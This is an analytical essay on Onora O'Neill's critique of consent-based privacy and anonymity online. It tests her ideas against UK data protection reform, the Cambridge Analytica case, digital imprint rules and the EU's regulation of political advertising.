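In the privacy chapter of *Duties and Rights 2* (2022), her book on digital communication, O'Neill calls the formulations of the right to privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention "quite dated". She points out that confidentiality, though often discussed alongside privacy, is not itself a human right, and concludes that protecting privacy online will probably take a wide range of ethical and epistemic standards. Risse defends human rights against her, but he agrees that better habits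 of giving consent are not a credible answer to the complexity of digital services.

### Lawful use without consent

A defender of European data protection can reply that O'Neill misdescribes the law. In 2011 she said that reusing personal data seemed to require either consent or a case for exceptional treatment. But consent was only one of several lawful grounds under the 1998 Act, as it is under the GDPR. A public hospital can use data that it needs for its public task. A company can rely on its legitimate interests, such as keeping its network secure, unless the individual's interests outweigh them. Whatever ground they choose, organisations must be able to show that they comply with the law's principles, which is a form of the accountability O'Neill asks for.

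This reply refutes her claim that the law makes research depend on consent, but not her account of consent itself, which still applies whenever an organisation relies on a ticked box. Her concern with trust is also relevant to the other grounds. A company that relies on legitimate interests weighs its own interests against its customers' and acts on the result, so customers have to trust its judgement unless they or the regulator can check it.

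The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended the GDPR as Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and its changes on research were fully in force by 5 February 2026. It lets people consent to a whole area of scientific research when researchers cannot yet fully identify their purposes. The request must meet recognised ethical standards, and participants must be able to consent to only part of the research where its purposes allow. This addresses O'Neill's 2011 complaint that patients cannot consent to studies nobody has thought of yet, but it does not make their consent better informed. On her account, someone who agrees to "cancer research" has not agreed to a study of whether cancer patients are bad insurance risks. The protection has to come from the ethical standards, which is close to the division of labour she proposed in 2001.

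The Act also treats scientific research, with safeguards, as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected data, unless it collected the data on the basis of consent. Suppose a hospital has scans from treating patients, collected under its public task, and a biobank has scans from volunteers who consented to cancer research. Both now want to study dementia. The hospital can use this presumption of compatibility, though it still needs a lawful ground for the new study and must respect confidentiality. The biobank will usually have to ask its volunteers again. The law firm Mills & Reeve says it is unclear how the rule applies when a second organisation wants data that the first collected by consent. The volunteers keep more control than the patients, so an organisation that expects to reuse data has a reason to avoid relying on consent.

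By O'Neill's standard, if consent is to play a smaller role, people need better ways to check what happens to their data. The Act is mixed on this. An organisation that reuses data for research need not tell each person if that would take disproportionate effort, provided it protects their interests in other ways, such as publishing the information. People who ask to see their data are entitled only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds, a limit the courts had already set. But organisations must now have a complaints procedure. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) scheduled this requirement for 19 June 2026.

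The rules on automated decisions have moved further from consent. They cover decisions with legal or similarly serious effects in which no human has meaningful involvement, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. The old law banned these with a few exceptions, including explicit consent. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards". The lender must give the applicant information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. For somebody who would have ticked any box to get the loan, a chance to challenge the refusal is probably worth more than a request for consent, but its value depends on what the lender tells her. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* allow general notices if they are clear and help people use these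 rights, but a general notice may not tell her why she was refused.

Stricter conditions remain for sensitive categories of data, such as health. A lender that wants a computer to decide from medical records needs the applicant's explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. But a lender might infer from shopping records that an applicant is ill. The stricter conditions then apply only if those records count as health data, and O'Neill thinks nobody can reliably sort data in this way. The classification matters more now that the Act has relaxed the rules for everything else.

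## Political messages online and the people who pay for them

Political campaigners, like lenders, can draw inferences from people's data, and they use those inferences to choose which voters see a message. A voter may object to this use of her data, but O'Neill thinks the message raises a further problem, because the voter and everyone else who has to live with the election result may be unable to find out who paid for the message.

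### How print became accountable

Socrates complained that written words travel without their author. O'Neill (2017) argues in *The age of the cyber romantics is coming to an end* that ancient Greece lacked settled practices for attributing, validating and commenting on texts. Such practices eventually resolved this problem, and readers came to treat writing as an especially reliable way to communicate. For print, new laws in areas such as defamation, copyright and misleading advertising defined what authors, printers and publishers were each accountable for.

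These rules help even readers who have never heard of them. A publisher who could lose a libel case has a reason to check a book before publishing it, so the publisher's name gives readers some assurance about things they cannot check themselves. Risse makes the related point that journalists could normally become influential as individuals only if readers knew who they were.

O'Neill (2022), in *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a speech to the House of Lords, warned that remedies for earlier disruptions were often extremely slow. England had printing from 1476 but no copyright statute until 1710. When Parliament required printers in 1799 to put their names and addresses on their work, its purpose was to help the government trace seditious pamphlets. Readers could use an imprint, a statement of who produced or paid for published material, to see who was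 responsible, but the government could also use it to identify people to prosecute.

Online platforms bypassed much of this. The notes to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* cite two sources on the decline of the older intermediaries: the Cairncross Review, an official inquiry into the future of British journalism, and figures on professional writers' falling earnings. Platforms are intermediaries too, since they decide which posts each user sees, but the law does not usually give them a publisher's duties. In 2013, O'Neill told *King's Review* that the internet was becoming "an arena of power".

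### One advertisement, from data to voter

Her historical example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2014 about 270,000 people took a personality quiz through a Facebook app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, who had not taken the quiz, and Kogan passed data to the consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the affair might have affected up to 87 million people.

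When the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, the government's minister in the Lords spoke of privacy. O'Neill asked whether such uses of data were not also "a breach of public interest". The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, fined Facebook £500,000, then the maximum, for failing to protect users' data. The fine did not settle who should be accountable for political messages that campaigners targeted using such data.

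In a hypothetical case set in Britain in 2017, a rich donor wants fewer young renters to vote in a closely fought constituency. He gives money to a company called Fair Future Ltd, which hires an analyst to identify young renters and pays Facebook to show them the message "Nobody on the ballot will cut your rent".

| Step | Who acts | Can the voter identify them? | Who can make them answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
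| Collecting data | An app maker and Facebook | Facebook, and perhaps the app maker | The Information Commissioner, for misuse of data |
| Choosing targets | The analyst | No | The Information Commissioner, if the office learns of the work |
| Buying the advertisement | Fair Future Ltd, with the donor's money | No | The Electoral Commission, if the company spends enough on the campaign to have to register |
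| Delivering it | Facebook | Yes, but not how its algorithm chose her | The courts, mainly if it keeps unlawful content online after a complaint |

The voter can name Facebook, which did not write the message, but she cannot name the donor who commissioned it. The advertisement is lawful, so she has no grounds to sue. It goes only to young renters, so opponents and journalists may never see it or be able to reply.

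In July 2019, O'Neill was the first witness in an inquiry by the Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2019). She distinguished a platform's users, who supply the data, from its customers, who pay to reach them. When a member asked who should be responsible for false information, she said she kept coming back to who commissions the content, because they hold the power.

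### Private and public harms

O'Neill separates private harms from public ones. Private harms, such as fraud, bullying and invasions of privacy, fall on particular people. A public harm damages something that people share, such as a fair election or a reliable press. A fraud victim can report her own loss to the police, but when someone corrupts an election, no citizen has a separate share of it to recover.

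O'Neill expects platforms to treat bullying and fraud differently from public harms. Bullying and fraud damage a company's reputation, so it has a commercial reason to reduce them. She doubts that companies will find a similar reason to limit public harms, since they earn money by selling the means to target people.

Public harms are also harder to find in any single message. O'Neill told the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies about the Trump campaign's efforts to deter black women from voting, with messages along the lines of "It's not really worth voting this time, is it?" This would do little harm coming from a neighbour, but a campaign that sends it thousands of times to selected people may keep some of them from voting. O'Neill usually prefers standards such as accuracy to tests of harm, but an accuracy rule would not stop this message either, because it is an opinion.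 The recipient would benefit most from knowing that the candidate she was likely to vote against had paid for it. This is probably the best argument for regulating the disclosure of sources before regulating content.

Hidden advertising may have little effect on votes. In July 2018 O'Neill admitted that a Lords committee she sat on had found no solid evidence of how far anyone controlled the content people received, although some witnesses suggested in private that the situation was worse than they would say in public. A year later she called it a weak response to say that nobody knows whether such messages influence people. She feared a decisive result that citizens did not believe had been reached fairly.

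That fear is an awkward basis for her argument, because if the advertisements have little effect, alarm about them could itself persuade the losing side that somebody stole the election. She has a stronger argument when she says that people must be able to judge whether an election was fair. Secret funding takes away some of the evidence they need, even if it never changes a vote.

### What O'Neill proposes

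According to Aytac, O'Neill argues in her 2022 book that the first step is to end anonymity for those who control or fund digital communication, including politicians and corporations that buy targeted advertisements. PERITIA's *New Book by Onora O'Neill on the Ethics of Online Communication* quotes an article in which she says that an unregulated online world gives powerful actors "a cloak of anonymity". In her October 2022 Lords speech, she names technology companies and data brokers (firms that trade in personal information).

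O'Neill accepts that journalists reporting on oppressive regimes may need anonymity, but she told the Lords in 2018 that whistleblowers need confidentiality more than anonymity. An editor or regulator who knows a source's identity can question her and still keep her name secret, which is impossible if nobody knows who she is. Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed Cambridge Analytica, worked with journalists who knew his identity before he spoke publicly under his own name.

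O'Neill suggested to the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies that political advertisements carry an imprint showing who placed them and how much they paid. She also wanted the Electoral Commission to have powers over campaigners other than parties and outside the official campaign period, and she called reform of its powers the most urgent task. Her own criticism of transparency could also apply to the imprint, since a voter who sees the name "Fair Future Ltd" learns nothing about the donor. Cardiff University's *On Anonymity* reports a similar point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that what matters morally is whether people can be identified, with or without a name.

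O'Neill once favoured a stronger remedy: treating platforms as publishers and making them liable for what they carry. In January 2018 she floated a compromise, under which a platform would be liable only for posts without a verifiable source. If the platform could show who had posted something, liability would pass to that person. By July 2018 she had given up the idea of treating platforms as publishers, because publishers have to read what they publish and no platform could read everything its users post, and because platforms could move to a country with easier laws.

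In *Digital Understanding*, another Lords speech, O'Neill (2017) supports teaching digital literacy but says it cannot offer enough protection while the legal and cultural standards of the online world remain so obscure. The young renter could be an expert on online advertising and still have no way to find out who the donor is. O'Neill also expects little from voluntary codes of ethics. She had heard that 70 or 80 were in circulation, and said they came with no justification and no clear account of how to put them into practice.

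She acknowledged to the committee that her proposals faced obstacles. Nobody has a secure definition of a political advertisement. When one member asked about a supermarket praising European cheese during a referendum on Europe, she did not say where to draw the line. People now campaign all year, and some are bloggers or influencers who may or may not be advertising. Others work from abroad, like the Macedonian villagers who made money from pro-Trump material in 2016. She warned that regulation might drive more of this activity overseas.

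### Known companies and vulnerable users

Aytac doubts that anonymity is the underlying problem with targeted advertising. The few near-monopolies that provide it are already well known. On this view, the problem is their private and arbitrary control over public debate, and focusing on their anonymous customers draws attention away from it.

Limiting the proposal to powerful actors does not answer this objection. The young renter knew that Facebook had shown her the advertisement, but this gave her no power over Facebook. O'Neill did address corporate power. She told the committee that large technology companies had bought some 1,200 start-ups, and she hoped that tax reform would restrain them. But she thought it unlikely that competition law could break them up, partly because people want services that connect them with everyone else.

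However, breaking up Facebook would not have exposed the donor, because five smaller platforms could each have sold Fair Future Ltd the same advertisement. Aytac's objection therefore counts against O'Neill's claim that ending anonymity must come first, but not against her case for identifying the buyers.

Aytac also argues that people need anonymity in democracies as well as under oppressive governments. Queer and feminist users may hide their names to avoid hostility, and employees may do so because their employers could punish them for their politics. Baroness Bull said in a debate on the Online Safety Bill that anonymity can be vital for people suffering domestic abuse (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Debates between Baroness Bull and Baroness Fox of Buckley*).

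O'Neill's proposal survives Aytac's objection only in its later, narrower form, which is limited to powerful actors. Her book would let a woman who posts about an abusive husband stay anonymous, because the woman neither controls nor funds a communications system. Some of O'Neill's earlier remarks would not allow this. In 2018 and 2019 she compared anonymous speakers on public affairs to people who throw stones from behind a hedge, and said that citizens do not need anonymity to exercise their civic rights. Her compromise on publishers' liability would also have given platforms a strong reason to demand identification from everyone.

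Even that form needs a threshold. An employee who pays £20 to promote a post about her employer's political donations is funding digital communication, but she is not powerful. A rule covering everyone who pays would reveal her identity to her employer, but a rich campaigner could evade a rule limited to large spenders by dividing his money among many small buyers.

### Imprints and online safety in Britain

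Lawmakers have since adopted several measures of the kinds O'Neill discussed. They acted for their own reasons, so the results test her ideas but can't be credited to her. Britain dealt with private and public harms largely in separate laws. When the government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019, O'Neill welcomed it but said that it was about private harms and contained little on harms to democracy. The minister replied that it covered disinformation, and that the Cabinet Office, the department responsible for the constitution, would report soon on threats to democracy.

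The Elections Act 2022 brought in digital imprints. In Hansard's *Elections Bill* (2022), the minister, Baroness Scott, calls the scheme one of the most comprehensive in the world. Anyone who pays for a political advertisement must give the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter publishes it. The rule applies all year round. IET's *Elections bill introduced aims for transparency in online campaigns* explains that the government intended it to cover campaigners anywhere in the world. Parties, candidates and registered campaigners must also put imprints on unpaid campaign material. The rules exempt private individuals who simply post their opinions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026).

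This meets O'Neill's demand for rules that apply beyond parties and official campaign periods, and the exemption protects most of the people Aytac worries about. But the imprint does not have to state the price, which O'Neill wanted, or where the promoter's money came from. Under these rules, the young renter would learn the name and address of Fair Future Ltd. She could look up its directors but might never find out who the donor was.

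The rules first applied to the local and general elections of 2024. *Making elections more transparent?* (Dommett, Luke and Gordon, 2025) audited campaigners' practice at the general election and found that compliance was technically possible but that practice varied considerably, depending on what each platform allowed and what campaigners chose to do. Voters cannot easily learn where to look if imprints differ from one platform to the next. The government's *Electoral Integrity Programme evaluation* found evidence that the police and the Electoral Commission had fulfilled their responsibilities. This finding does not show whether voters read imprints or judge messages any better because of them.

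One gap in the rules is that groups that spend too little to register with the Electoral Commission do not need imprints on unpaid campaign material. The Representation of the People Bill, which was before Parliament in February 2026, would extend the rules to this material.

The White Paper led to the Online Safety Act 2023. Smith (2023), in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, describes a "monster Bill" of almost 250 pages whose oddities make sense only in light of its history. The draft Bill of 2021 included measures against anonymous abuse, and the government commissioned Revealing Reality's *Report into the Connection between Abuse and Anonymity*. Ministers later dropped rules on material that was legal but harmful to adults and, as Baroness Fox recalls in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill*, replaced them with "user empowerment" duties, which require the largest services to give adults more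 control over what they see. The Act also requires those services to offer adults a way to verify their identity and to let users filter out unverified accounts.

Verification is optional, so the woman with the abusive husband can stay anonymous, though fewer people may see what she writes. But verification identifies only the account holder and not who funds a message, so Fair Future Ltd could post from a verified account while its donor stayed hidden. O'Neill's proposal would instead identify the donor, without requiring the woman to identify herself.

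### The European Union's advertising rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to what O'Neill asked for. An advertisement must identify its sponsor and, where there is one, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. An accompanying notice must give the amount spent. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. If the donor controlled Fair Future Ltd, the young renter could learn his name and what the company had spent, but if he only gave it money, she might still not find out who he was.

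Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU, saying these rules created too much legal uncertainty. Their withdrawal should keep buyers like Fair Future Ltd out of the two companies' advertising systems, but it also excludes parties and charities willing to publish their names and budgets. Buyers who want to stay hidden can still pay people to post for them. The regulation covers such payments, but they are harder to detect than advertisements sold through a platform's own system.

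The withdrawal strengthens Aytac's case about power. Two companies whose names everyone knew decided to stop selling advertisements to campaigners in 27 countries, and voters had no say. The withdrawal also suggests that O'Neill overestimated how much the companies needed political customers, since they gave up that business but kept selling targeted advertising to shops and manufacturers. She was more accurate about the limits of law in her 2017 speech, when she said that states could not secure standards for the digital world by legislation alone and would need the cooperation of those who hold power in it. The EU set conditions for selling political advertisements but could not make Google and Meta sell them.
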